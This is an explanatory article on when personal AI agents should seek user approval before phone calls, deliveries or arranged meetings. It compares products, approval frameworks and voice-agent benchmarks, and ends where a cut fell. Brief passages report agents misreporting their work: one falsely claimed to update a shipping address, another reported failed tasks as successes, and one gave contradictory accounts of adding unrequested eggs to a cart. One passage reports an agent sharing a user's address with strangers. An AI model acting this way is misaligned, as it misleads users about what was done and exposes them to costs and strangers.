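# When AI assistants should ask before making phone calls or arranging physical meetings

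## What the rule says and which assistants it applies to

A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for someone by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a phone line, whereas a chatbot only answers. Anyone who builds an agent has to decide which actions it may take alone and which it should first check with the person it works for. Under one common rule, unless that person has said otherwise, the agent asks before it speaks to someone live, as in a phone call, or changes something in the physical world, as when it orders a delivery or arranges for two people to meet. The rule applies even if the agent may handle comparable tasks alone on a screen. It is a design pattern rather than a published standard. Companies have built parts of it into their products, each in its own words, and some require the agent to ask about different actions.

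Suppose a patient tells her agent to move Tuesday's dental check-up to a morning the following week. If the clinic has a booking page, the agent signs in, compares the free slots with her calendar, books Thursday at ten and tells her what it has done. The rule doesn't require the agent to stop and ask her at any point, provided she already lets it handle online bookings.

Now suppose the clinic takes changes by phone only. The agent can still read the calendar, find the clinic's number and work out which mornings to ask for. Before calling, it messages her to explain that the clinic has no online form, asks whether it should call and request Thursday or Friday morning, and waits for her answer. If she says yes, it calls and speaks to a receptionist.

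Both routes end with the same entry in the clinic's diary. On the second route, though, a receptionist has to deal with the agent's questions as they come, and the agent has to deal with hers, while the patient may be nowhere near. (Submitting the form also changes where two people will be on Thursday morning, so the line is less clean than the errand makes it look.)

### The terms

The patient is the *user*, the person the agent acts for. The receptionist is the *other party*, a person whom the agent calls, meets or sends somewhere, and who did not choose to deal with the agent. *Escalation* means stopping before an action and passing the decision to a human. *Approval* is the user's explicit yes to a stated action before it happens. It covers only that action, so a yes to calling the clinic about Thursday or Friday does not cover accepting a slot on Monday evening or trying a different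 dentist. A *default* is what the agent does when the user has set no rule of her own.

The rule applies when an action has an *analog-world effect*, which is an effect on a person in live conversation or on where people and things physically are. A phone call has a *live effect*, and a visit or a delivery has a *physical effect*.

Escalation differs from a clarifying question, which concerns what the user wants. An agent that knows exactly what a patient wants, including the hour of the appointment, would still escalate before phoning the clinic. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, covers clarifying questions. Virtualization Review (2024) reported that, under the first version, a model should ask when a live user's request is markedly unclear, and should by default go ahead without asking when the developer has marked the setting as non-interactive.

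### Four ways to treat an action

A designer can give any particular action one of four treatments.

1. The agent acts alone. Looking up the clinic's opening hours would fall here in almost any product. OpenAI's dots, a line of always-on agents, also search by themselves for work that might need doing, but during that search they have read-only access to the user's apps, as Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* explains, so they cannot send or change anything.
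2. The agent acts under *standing permission*, which is approval given in advance for a defined class of actions. The patient might tell it to phone the clinic whenever an appointment clashes with her work calendar. OpenAI, in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), describes users as giving dots goals and defining what they can do on their own.
3. The agent asks first. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. It prepared the invoice, and sent it only after he had approved.
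4. The agent hands the step back. Here a yes is not enough, because the user has to perform the step herself. Changing a password always stays with the user of a dot, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*.

A single errand can involve several of these. Google's calling feature, Call for Me, hands any payment or sharing of health information back to the user, according to *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* (Chen, 2026). So if the dentist's receptionist asks whether the patient still takes blood thinners, or wants a card number to hold the slot, the patient has to come on the line even though she approved the call, because approval given beforehand can't cover everything a conversation may bring up.

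The user can change a default but not a prohibition. The patient can tell her agent to stop asking about calls to clinics, or to require her approval for web bookings too. Claude Duet, a personal agent from the AI company Anthropic, has both kinds of rule. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* reports that the agent shows the user what it plans to do and waits for her decision before it sends a message or makes a payment, but may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even if she approves.

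OpenAI's documents contain the same distinction. Virtualization Review says the Model Spec's defaults "explicitly yield final control to the developer/user". By contrast, *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, UCSF's guide to those documents, notes that no one lower in OpenAI's hierarchy of instructions can override rules at its top two levels, root and system. A block is not always a prohibition in this sense. The Custom Rules that come with dots let users sort actions into those a dot takes independently, those that need approval and those it may not take at all. A user who has put phone calls in the last group can still move them to another.

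The rule about calls and meetings is a default that users can change, and this affects the arguments about it. Someone who thinks adults should be free to let software phone their dentist could object to a prohibition on those grounds, but can object to a default only because being asked, or changing a setting, is a nuisance. The company's choice of default still matters because it applies to users who never look at the settings.

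### Which agents can place a call

In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings on someone's behalf. *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* (Lilly, 2026) describes the company's current product as a sort of spiritual successor to Duplex.

That product is Call for Me, which Google launched on 24 September 2026. Gemini, Google's AI assistant, works through the automated menus, waits on hold and then talks to whoever answers. Engadget's *Pixel 11's Call For Me feature begins preliminary rollout* gives moving a haircut appointment as one of Google's examples, a task similar to the dentist errand. The user can follow a live transcript and take over at any point. Few people can use it so far, because it requires a Pixel 11 phone, a paid Gemini subscription, a place in the public beta of Google's phone app, and residence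 in the United States (Oberoi, 2026, *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*).

Meta's agent, Muse, reached more people. Meta tested the calling feature in September 2026 with early adopters who requested it, and in November opened it to everyone in the United States with a paid Muse subscription, which starts at $20 a month. Meta counts more than 10 million Muse users, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026), but that figure includes people on the free plan, who cannot use the feature. Muse phones only US businesses. Da Costa's *Muse Now Lets AI Make Phone Calls to U.S. Businesses* reports that Muse gives the user a transcript and a summary after a call, and that Meta had not yet published full documentation of the feature's limits. Smaller products also make calls, including Genspark, CALL-E and the Concierge service of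 the startup Instinct, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*.

How much the rule requires of these products depends on how the user phrases the request. In Google's sample request, which Droid Life's *Your Pixel 11 and Gemini are Going to Make Calls for You* (2026) reproduces, the user tells Gemini to call a named pizza place and add one more pizza to an order. She has named the action and the other party, so her instruction already amounts to approval, and a further question would add little. A Muse user can be vaguer. She asks the agent to contact a business about some task, and Muse then identifies the business, finds the number and chooses which of her details to pass on, according to Tom's Guide. Her request covers making a call but perhaps not the choice of company, and it may well not cover which details to share. A patient who says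 only that she wants her appointment moved has not mentioned a phone, so an agent that dials has chosen a live call by itself. The rule matters most in cases like this last one, which should become more common as companies sell agents that pursue goals over days instead of carrying out single commands.

OpenAI's dots are agents of that sort, but OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026 without announcing any way for them to phone other people. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". The calls mentioned in Engadget's launch report are from the user to her dot. OpenAI added text messages in late October, but a dot can text only its own user, as Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026) reports. These limits seem not to have changed by early December, when OpenAI opened dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan and to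 users in Europe. The Geek's *OpenAI открыла доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту Dots подписчикам ChatGPT Plus*, a Russian report on that expansion, says OpenAI plans to give each dot an email address and let it join work meetings, take notes and carry out instructions during the meeting. It does not mention outgoing calls. Even without phone calls, a dot that joined meetings would be in live contact with other people.

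Claude Duet, which Anthropic released in October 2026 as a research preview with a waiting list, apparently cannot call either. Coverage of the launch describes morning briefings, scheduling, documents and purchases, but no phone feature. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Anthropic admits the agent is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets. Either agent might still be able to call through a connected app, since Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and Duet to more than 6,000, but none of these reports describes an agent doing so.

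For now, the part of the rule about phone calls applies to Call for Me, Muse and their smaller rivals. The part about physical meetings applies more widely, because an agent needs only a checkout page to send out a courier. Duet can buy things through two digital wallets if the user approves each purchase, and dots need confirmation for important actions, including purchases.

### OpenAI's earlier rule for Operator

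Before any of these products appeared, OpenAI had published a different rule for when an agent should ask for confirmation. Operator, which the company released in January 2025, was an agent that used a web browser as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. In its announcement, as quoted by Futurism, OpenAI told users that Operator should ask for approval before any "significant action", such as submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with it, words the rule slightly differently, saying that the agent asks before it finalizes actions that "affect the state of the world".

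OpenAI made the list by grading tasks and actions on how much they could harm the user or others and how easily a bad outcome could be reversed. It decided that financial transactions, emails and deleting calendar events needed safeguards, and that the agent should refuse the riskiest tasks, such as trading stocks. After training on these policies, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92 percent of the cases that called for it across 607 test tasks. It also refused 94 percent of a separate set of high-risk tasks, all of which it should have refused. A prohibition that relies on training alone can therefore sometimes fail, as a default can.

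Operator's rule does not depend on the medium, so it is stricter than the analog-world rule in some cases and looser in others. Operator would stop before sending an email to the dentist's office, but the analog-world rule lets an assistant send the same email without asking, because nobody has to respond to it live. Operator would probably also stop before submitting the web form from the opening errand, since that changes a booking. If Operator had been able to phone, its rule would have allowed a call to ask whether the clinic opens on Saturdays, because the call makes nothing final. The analog-world rule requires the assistant to ask the user before making that call, because a receptionist has to pick up.

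OpenAI had some evidence for sorting actions by consequence. Before adding the safeguards, it ran the agent on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food delivery. A rule covering only live and physical effects would have applied to the food order but not to the other four, including the reminder, which could have done the most harm. The trial was small, and the agent was confined to a browser and could not make phone calls, so the results don't show how often calls go wrong or how badly.

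Anthropic's list for Duet is more like Operator's than like the analog-world rule. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it designed the agent to ask before it sends a message, pays, signs a document or deletes anything. The agent can do all four without speaking aloud. The two kinds of rule are compatible, since a company that added calling to an agent like Duet could add phone calls to the existing list.

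## Where the line between digital and analog-world actions falls

A company that builds the rule into an agent has to define analog actions by either their channel or their effect. Under the *channel test*, an action counts if the agent carries it out over a phone line or with a body, such as a robot or vehicle. Under the *effect test*, an action counts if it leads to the agent speaking live with a person or causes someone or something to move.

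Under both tests, calling a dentist's receptionist is an analog-world action and looking up the clinic's opening hours online is not. Booking a plumber through a website is one only under the effect test, because the agent uses nothing but a web page, yet the booking brings a stranger to the user's door.

The effect test also covers changing a dental appointment online, so the patient's agent may do this without asking only because she has given it standing permission. Taken literally, the test covers most bookings and every delivery, so a company that adopts it will need its users to grant many such permissions.

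Researchers have drawn the line either by physical feedback or by consequences. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines physical AI as systems that perceive, model and act upon the physical world through continuous feedback. By that definition, an agent that books a plumber is ordinary digital software, because it gets no such feedback from the repair. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, instead rate a system by its "environmental coupling", meaning how directly its actions affect anything outside it. They point out that one short request from one program to another may affect a live bank or hospital.

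### Five cases near the line

| Case | Channel test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|
| Call answered only by an automated menu | Catches | Misses, unless the call sets off a delivery or a visit |
| Voicemail | Catches | Misses, unless the message sends someone somewhere |
| Calendar invitation to outsiders | Misses | Catches a meeting in person, misses a video meeting |
| Smart-lock command | Catches only if a lock counts as a body | Catches |
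| Online grocery order that brought 72 unrequested eggs | Misses | Catches the checkout, misses the step of filling the cart |

Suppose an agent phones a pharmacy's refill line, where a recording asks for the prescription number and nobody ever picks up. The call has no live effect, so under the effect test the agent could dial without asking. But the agent often can't know in advance that nobody will pick up. Many automated menus lead to a person, and Google's Call for Me works through them to reach one. An agent could dial first and ask the user only if a human answers, but then an employee has to wait while the user looks for her phone. In practice, the agent has to ask before dialing unless it knows that the line is fully automated.

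The reverse happens when an agent calls expecting a receptionist and reaches voicemail. The recipient can replay the message and answer when it suits her, much as with an email. Under the channel test, the agent still can't leave the voicemail, though it can send the same words by email. The effect test treats the two alike because it depends on what the message asks for, and "Please come at nine on Thursday" asks a person to go somewhere in either form.

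If an agent sends two outsiders a calendar invitation for lunch at a café, they will travel across town only if they accept, so a company using the effect test has to say whether a probable effect is enough. An invitation to a video meeting falls outside both tests because nobody travels and the agent speaks to no one, although two strangers may give up an hour of their day.

The smart lock shows how vague "body" is. If any motor the agent controls counts as a body, then a lock is one, but if only robots and vehicles count, unlocking a door is just another message sent through an app. Companies may soon have to settle this for many more devices. Zhu and Cai describe a preview that Anthropic released in August 2026 of its Model Hardware Standard, a software layer through which agents could find and operate many kinds of programmable device. The effect test gives the right answer about the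 lock for a poor reason, because it relies on the bolt moving, when what matters is who can now walk in. Read literally, it would also miss an oven that an agent switches on, since the oven heats up without moving. A better wording would cover any change in the physical state of things, though it would also cover every lamp and thermostat.

Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that Matt Smith of the investment firm Rebellionaire received four 18-egg cartons in November 2026 after his AI agent added them to his online shopping cart. When Smith asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the photo of his shopping list. Smith replied that eggs weren't on the list, and the agent then wrote that it had added them for no reason. The account rests on screenshots that Smith posted himself.

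Smith may well have approved the purchase, since the agent's own message refers to "the cart you checked out", although headlines presented the agent as ordering by itself. Ziua News' *Un agent AI s-a apucat să cumpere ouă, fără să-i ceară nimeni* (2026), a Romanian report on the episode, makes the same point and adds that the only certain error was adding the eggs. Adding items to a cart moves nothing, so the effect test doesn't apply until checkout. OpenAI deliberately drew this boundary in Operator, whose built-in instructions were to ask at the final step and not before putting items in a cart. Willison published part of those instructions, which Johann Rehberger had obtained, in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. A user with 72 stray eggs in her cart would therefore get one question, at the end, and it would help her only if she read the list of items.

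### What each test costs

The channel test is easy to enforce because a company can build the check into the phone tool, which then won't dial until the user approves. The check doesn't depend on the judgment of the language model that runs the agent, so neither the model's errors nor hidden instructions on a web page can bypass it. Engineers can also verify that the check works by trying to dial without approval.

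The drawback of the channel test is that digital messages with physical results go through unchecked, as with the plumber, the lunch and the groceries. The test would also miss a case like one Landymore mentions, in which a man said that Meta's Muse had given his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace and sent them to his home. It may even encourage agents to use digital messages for errands. An agent that needs approval to phone a plumber but not to fill in his web form will finish sooner with the form, even though the plumber comes either way.

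The effect test covers these cases, but it requires the agent to predict what its actions will lead to. It is easy to predict that a grocery order will end in a delivery, but harder to predict where a conversation with a buyer will go. The agent may start by answering a question about the price and three messages later be discussing a time for a visit. Errors are also most harmful in the situations the agent understands least, because it will not ask about a visit it fails to foresee.

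Designers can remove some of the guesswork by having software check the details of an action instead of relying on the agent's forecast. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, sorts software agents' actions by risk this way. Adding a private event and rescheduling a meeting with a notice to the attendees are both calendar actions, but the second gets a higher risk grade. Software could similarly look for an outside email address or a delivery slot and ask the user whenever it finds one. That would catch the café lunch and the groceries. It would miss an ordinary text message inviting someone over, unless the software could also recognize invitations in free text, which would again require prediction. Younesi also warns against trusting the labels that toolmakers attach to their own tools, and calls for a locally kept list of allowed actions.

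### Where published schemes draw the line

Most published schemes for sorting agents' actions use neither test. This section compares how they would classify two errands: a phone call to book a restaurant table for four, and a plumber's visit to the user's home, which the agent arranges online. No scheme discussed here includes either errand, so the classifications are inferred from each scheme's wording, although the finance scheme has an example close to the restaurant call.

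OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) covers agents that teams share inside a company. By default, a human must approve actions that can write, meaning that they change something in a connected app, though the agent's builder can change this default. The plumber's booking would probably count as a write if the agent makes it through a connected app. The restaurant call is less certain. It changes the restaurant's diary, but the agent isn't connected to that diary, so a builder who followed the wording strictly could exclude the call from the approval rule.

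Sorting actions by whether they change something also produces very broad classes. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, divides them into tools for perception, reasoning and action. Editing a file and steering a drone both count as action, as would both errands. This category is adequate for counting tools, but an assistant that asked before everything in it would interrupt users over file edits.

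*SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, lets the agent use its own memory and workspace freely, but by default requires consent each time it uses a tool that reaches beyond them. Both errands would need approval, but so would a harmless task like looking up the restaurant's opening hours through an outside service. *SemaClaw* concedes that asking about every tool call would make an agent unusable, but exempting internal tools gives the user limited relief because most of a personal agent's errands lie outside its workspace.

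**Reversibility and reach.** Younesi grades actions by how easily someone can undo them and how widely they spread:

- R0 actions only read.
- R1 actions are reversible and have little impact, such as saving an unsent draft.
- R2 actions are visible to outsiders or touch money or privacy, such as sending an email to an external address.
- R3 actions destroy something or are difficult to reverse, such as canceling an outside organizer's meeting and notifying everyone.

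The restaurant booking would fall in R2. A call just to ask whether the restaurant opens on Sundays would arguably be R0, because it changes nothing. The plumber's visit is R2 while the user can still cancel it, and it gets closer to R3 as the appointment approaches. These classifications are extrapolations, since Younesi's examples come from calendar, email, file and search tools.

The grades also have little evidence behind them so far. Younesi calls them research annotations and uses them to help decide when a small language model should pass a step to a larger model, rather than to a person. In a test of 52 tasks, with the same share of steps passed to the larger model, the system completed 82.7 percent of tasks both with and without the risk information. Wrong actions graded R2 or above made up 3.8 percent of steps with the information and 5.8 percent without it, a difference of one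 step.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, considers commitment as well as reversibility. The agent may carry out low-risk, reversible actions by itself if the system can audit them, but it needs explicit confirmation for anything high-risk, irreversible or carrying a real-world commitment. Reserving a table or booking a plumber makes a commitment, so both would need confirmation, while the question about Sunday opening would not. OpenAI gave Operator a similar rule.

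*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve classes of action, from reading data (A1) to creating further agents (A12), and gives each a reversibility rating where one applies. It rates external communication (A7) "hard to reverse" and includes contacting a third party as an example. The restaurant call therefore almost certainly belongs in A7, but so would an email to the restaurant, because the class doesn't depend on whether anyone has to respond live.

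No class covers a person, such as the plumber, going to someone's house. A message to him is A7, and a deposit that the user can still cancel might be A8, the class for limited transactions. This omission is reasonable for banks, and the draft says that experts in other fields would have to adapt the details. An action's class also doesn't determine whether the agent must ask. A bank lists which classes an agent may and may not carry out, and separately records how much the agent does alone. At one of the five levels of autonomy, for instance, a person approves every material action.

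*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates each agent as a complete system. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts it in the high-risk tier. Physical agents, which the framework describes as operating in vehicles, robots and industrial equipment, get a 3 on four dimensions: autonomy, authority to act, how far harm could spread, and irreversibility. Their total is 23 out of 36.

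The other scores weaken the case for treating physical action as a separate category. Agents that use ordinary software tools have a total score of 25, higher than the robots, and four of the seven types of agent are in the high-risk tier. The restaurant-calling agent would probably count as a tool-using agent and so be high-risk. The agent that books the plumber could also be a tool-using agent, or it could be a transaction agent, a type that totals 15 and is in the medium tier. It would not be a physical agent, because the plumber does the physical work.

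The medium rating for transaction agents is doubtful. Liu and colleagues define these agents as able to execute financial or commercial actions, yet give them a 1 for authority to act, which in their rubric means read-only or advisory. Full authority to execute transactions scores a 3, and a 3 on any dimension would make these agents high-risk as well. The scores are illustrative and describe typical agents, so a small change in how an assessor reads the rubric can move an agent up a tier.

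The concept closest to the analog-world rule is Zhu and Cai's scale of environmental coupling. It runs from simulations that an operator can reset to shared social and physical environments where effects are hard to reverse. Phone calls and deliveries would both sit toward the high end, which is a reason to group them. But the scale gives no reason to treat a call more strictly than an email, because a written message to a stranger also enters a shared social environment. The scale is also continuous, with no point at which an agent has to ask.

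### Four risk levels for phone calls

*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an agent that makes and answers phone calls for its user. The paper's table has a row for each situation in which the agent might call and a column for each risk indicator, such as privacy, data confidentiality, and whether anyone can audit the call afterwards. An assessor marks which indicators each situation satisfies and gives it an overall level, which determines the response.

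- At level 0 the user accepts the risk and the agent calls independently.
- At level 1 the agent reduces the risk by studying the user's past calls to find safer options.
- At level 2 the user transfers the risk by choosing an AI service with enough insurance.
- At level 3 the agent gives up the call.

A restaurant booking discloses little more than a name and a time, so it would probably be level 0 or 1. The levels apply only to calls, so the plumber's visit has a level only if the agent arranges it by phone. That call would give out a home address, which counts against it on privacy and might put it at level 2. Both levels are guesses, because the scenario is hypothetical and the paper does not specify how many failed indicators put a call at each level.

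The remedies are also questionable. Studying past calls to protect privacy means reading private records, and insurance pays for damage without making it less likely. More surprisingly, the agent doesn't stop and ask the user at any of the four levels. Mo and colleagues do call the user the "approver" when they discuss who is responsible for a mistaken call, but in that example the user has already told the agent whom to call. On this scale, an agent that decides by itself to make a call would either dial or drop the idea without consulting the user.

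## Phone calls: why a live conversation is hard to supervise

One reason to treat a phone call more strictly than an email is that nobody can check a call before it happens. If the dental patient's agent drafts an email to the clinic, she can read it, change Thursday to Friday and approve the exact words the clinic will receive. Before a call, she can approve only a plan, such as which clinic to phone and which mornings to ask for, because most of what the agent says will depend on the receptionist's replies.

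An email can also get an unexpected reply, such as the clinic offering a different day. But the exchange then waits until someone answers, so the agent can show the patient the offer and draft a second email for her to approve. On the phone, the agent has a second or two to produce each sentence, and it relies throughout the call on the one approval she gave at the start.

A more detailed plan narrows the difference. Journal du Net's *On a testé Mitra, l'IA qui appelle à votre place* reports that Mitra, an app that makes calls for its user, reviews the information it has before calling and asks for whatever is missing. The patient could also tell her agent not to accept a Monday appointment or agree to any charge. But she can't foresee everything the receptionist might say, and writing out a long list of instructions could take longer than phoning the clinic herself.

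### The steps of a call

The agent can make a mistake before the call begins. If the patient has said only "the dentist", the agent has to look up the number, and it may find an old listing or the practice's other branch. A receptionist there might book her in as a new patient without either side noticing. The patient can easily catch this mistake when she approves the call if the request shows the clinic's name and number.

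After dialing, the agent has to work out who or what has answered. *FEND* (2026), a paper on outgoing calls by voice agents, distinguishes a person from voicemail, a company's automated system and a call screener, which is software that answers for an individual and asks who is calling. An agent that mistakes a recorded greeting for a receptionist will explain the patient's appointment to a machine. Telling people from machines may get harder as companies use conversational voice models to answer their phones. Yelp, for instance, uses OpenAI's voice model GPT-Live-1 to answer reservation and food-order calls, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

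If an automated menu answers, the agent has to get through it. *INSURE-Dial* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a pharmacy's agent that phones insurance companies. The agent is supposed to keep its answers to a machine short, work out from context which key to press, and give only the patient's own number if prompted for one. A wrong key can put the call in the wrong queue, and the agent may find out only after a long hold. Muse waited on the line for 15 minutes on a call to a Volvo dealership, according to a Meta employee's post quoted by Engadget. Some agents also redial when nobody picks up. The software company Base44 says its Superagent does this on a set schedule, according to a press release cited in TechRadar's *‘Hi, it’s AI speaking’*. If the number is wrong, such an agent could disturb the same stranger several times.

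Once a person speaks, the agent has to recognize the words over a line that strips out part of the sound. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice systems over a simulated phone line. The systems misheard about one in six of the credentials callers spoke to prove their identity, and even the most accurate system had an error rate of 10.4 percent. Accents and background noise add to the problem. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports that real-world speech exposes recognition failures that tests on clean recordings miss.

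The agent also has to decide when the other person has finished speaking, which people do by anticipating the end. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) recorded 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors and found that, when one speaker handed over smoothly, the other typically began about 0.15 seconds before the first had stopped. None of the 14 systems tested could do the same without too many false alarms.

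Two of those systems show the trade-off. One OpenAI detector, which waits for silence, mistook 52.5 percent of pauses in the middle of a turn for its end, so an agent using it would often cut the receptionist off. Another, which also checks whether the sentence sounds complete, made that mistake only 1.8 percent of the time but caught just 30.3 percent of real endings within the three seconds allowed, so an agent using it would often leave her waiting. The best system overall caught 84.5 percent of endings, with a typical delay of 0.37 seconds, and mistook 5.5 percent of pauses for endings.

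Interruptions are similarly difficult because the start of an attempt to take over sounds like an "mm-hmm" that only means "go on". The silence-based detector treated nearly half of those acknowledgments as interruptions. An agent that relied on it might stop partway through the patient's date of birth because the receptionist murmured to show she was writing it down.

An agent on a phone call has little time to compose a reply. *EVA-Bench* (2026) puts the usual gap between human turns at about 0.2 seconds, which no voice agent in its tests could match. A text agent can work on a difficult message for a minute without the recipient knowing, but on the phone a long silence sounds like a dropped call. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live-1 can pass harder reasoning to a text model and keep talking while it waits. This fills the silence, but an "okay" said during the wait can sound like agreement.

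Agreement is the step where an error can commit the user to something. The agent may hear every word correctly and answer at the right moment without having the authority to agree. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the general point that researchers have fairly mature measures of turn-taking, but good turn-taking doesn't settle whether a requested action is authorized.

Finally, the agent reports back, and its report can be wrong even if the call went well. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated call in which an agent told a customer that it had updated her shipping address when it had changed nothing. Some such errors are ordinary software faults. *DuplexAgent-RSI* (2026) describes a voice system that could report a failed task as a success. After a repair, these concealed failures disappeared from its developers' own tests. But even with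 better software, a personal agent usually can't check the clinic's diary, so its report depends on what it heard.

### An offer with a fee

Suppose it is four o'clock on a Friday afternoon. The patient has approved a call to ask for an appointment on Thursday or Friday morning of next week and is now in a meeting. The receptionist tells the agent that both mornings are full, but that someone has just canceled for Monday at eight. Canceling with less than three days' notice costs $40. The receptionist asks whether she should book the Monday slot.

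The patient's calendar is free on Monday at eight, but she approved two other mornings and never mentioned a fee. Because Monday at eight is less than three days away, the fee would apply as soon as the agent accepted. If she came out of her meeting ten minutes later and didn't want the appointment, she would owe $40.

If the agent declines the slot, it keeps to the plan, but the slot may go to the next caller, and the patient might have been glad to have it. The agent could ask the receptionist to wait while it messages the patient, but she may not look at her phone for half an hour. Some products let the patient take over the call, but she would have to see the message for that too. The agent's best option is probably to ask whether the clinic can hold the slot until five and promise to call back. The receptionist would have to agree, and she may refuse because she has other patients to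 call.

If the clinic had emailed the same offer, the patient could have read it after her meeting and decided for herself, but she might have lost the slot by then.

So far the agent has understood everything, but the errors described above can make the call go worse. If the receptionist pauses after "Monday at eight", the agent may think she has finished and accept, and she books the slot before mentioning the charge. The agent may also mishear "forty dollars" as "fourteen", or say "okay" to show that it is following, which the receptionist takes as a yes. The patient's approval of the call beforehand doesn't prevent any of these misunderstandings.

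### How reliable voice agents are

Ray and colleagues built τ-Voice to measure how much ability an agent loses when it has to speak. A simulated customer phones a company's voice agent with one of 278 tasks in retail, air travel or telecoms, and a program compares the company's records afterwards with what they should be. The tasks come from an older test for text agents, so voice and text results can be compared directly. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85 percent. Three voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed between 31 and 51 percent with clear audio, and between 26 and 38 percent with background noise, varied accents and customers who often interrupted.

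On the retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added these difficulties one at a time. Accents lowered scores by an average of 10 percentage points, interruptions and similar behavior by 7, and noise by 4. The effect of accents varied widely between systems, with xAI's falling from 48 to 30 percent and Google's losing one point. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the exact figures may not carry over to real speakers. The most common obstacle was confirming the customer's identity, because agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them letter by letter.

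Those systems are already out of date. Sierra, which developed the test and sells customer-service agents, reports in its update *𝜏-voice* that the best voice score rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that by the end of October the public leaderboard showed GPT-Live-1 at 84.7 percent on the English tasks. This is about level with the best text agents of the spring, so on this test most of the gap between voice and text closed within a year. The original τ-Voice scores are therefore no longer enough to support the argument that assistants should ask before calling because voice agents fail most of their tasks.

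Other tests from 2026 give lower scores, although they cover different systems and tasks.

| Test | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DuplexWorld (August) | Handles calls on banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and logistics, and guides a pedestrian | Best of five systems succeeds in 49.0 percent of single attempts |
| VAmoS Part Deux (September) | Handles several requests from an energy customer in one call | 14 configurations complete 17.3 to 44.7 percent |
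| Joi-Bench-Task (November) | Runs several tasks while the user changes or interrupts them | Four of five agents omit at least 23 percent of a report after an interruption |

In DuplexWorld, the two leading systems succeeded on all three attempts only about half as often as they succeeded once, so a user who has seen her agent handle one call well should be careful about assuming it will handle the next. Results also varied by subject. One OpenAI system completed 20.0 percent of the banking tasks and 67.4 percent of the travel tasks.

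Bhosale and colleagues also found that a pleasant conversation doesn't reliably indicate that the agent did its job. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic scored better on turn-taking than Google's Gemini model, but it completed 1.9 percent of tasks at best over three attempts, while Gemini completed 39.8 percent on a single attempt. The other party may not notice a failure. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) reports that simulated callers often accepted incorrect outcomes, and a receptionist may likewise end a call satisfied after writing down the wrong appointment. The paper also reports that a television in the background disrupted most of the systems.

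Joi-Bench-Task is the most relevant of these tests to the cancellation fee, because it measures whether an agent keeps track of a job when the user changes the requests. In some of its conversations, the user asks for five things and then, while the agent is still working, adds a sixth, withdraws one or asks for one of them first. Without any change, the five agents reported every required result in an average of 80 percent of cases. When the user added a sixth request, the average fell to 59 percent. The paper's headline figure is 55 percent for the best agent, which seems to count a scenario only if the agent succeeded on all three kinds of change, since the same agent scored between 75 and 80 percent on each kind separately.

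He and colleagues also had the simulated user interrupt a spoken report with a question. The agents always answered the question, but on average they returned to the unfinished report only 49 percent of the time. Similarly, if the dentist's receptionist asked for the patient's date of birth just as an agent was about to check whether the new slot carried a charge, the agent might answer and never ask about the charge.

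After interruptions, GPT-Live-1 left out 3.5 percent of the information, while the other four left out between 23 and 79 percent. It did worse when the user withdrew a request, and kept reporting the unwanted result in 60 percent of cases. The interruption result fits OpenAI's claim that the model handles interruptions more smoothly than the company's earlier voice models. OpenAI also says that in early trials at the language-tutoring company Speak, the model cut interruptions of learners by almost 80 percent.

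The dental call differs from all these tests because the patient's agent is the caller and has no access to the clinic's records. In the tests, the agent usually works for the company that the customer phones, or speaks directly to its own user, and it can look up or change records with its tools. Booking a check-up is simpler than many of the test tasks, so the agent might succeed more often than these scores suggest, but the receptionist controls the diary and the terms of the booking.

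There is much less evidence about outgoing calls to real businesses. A journalist at Journal du Net tested Mitra in 2025 by having it call a restaurant, a hairdresser and a hotel, among others. The agent got a shop's opening hours with little trouble. When a restaurant said it didn't take reservations, the agent sensibly asked how else one could book, but it sounded robotic and answered slowly. Many of the people it called hung up as soon as they realized they weren't talking to a human. This handful of calls is too few to give a success rate, and the technology has since improved. But the calls show a kind of failure that tests with the simulated customers can't reveal, because those customers are more patient than real people.

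### What a second call can repair

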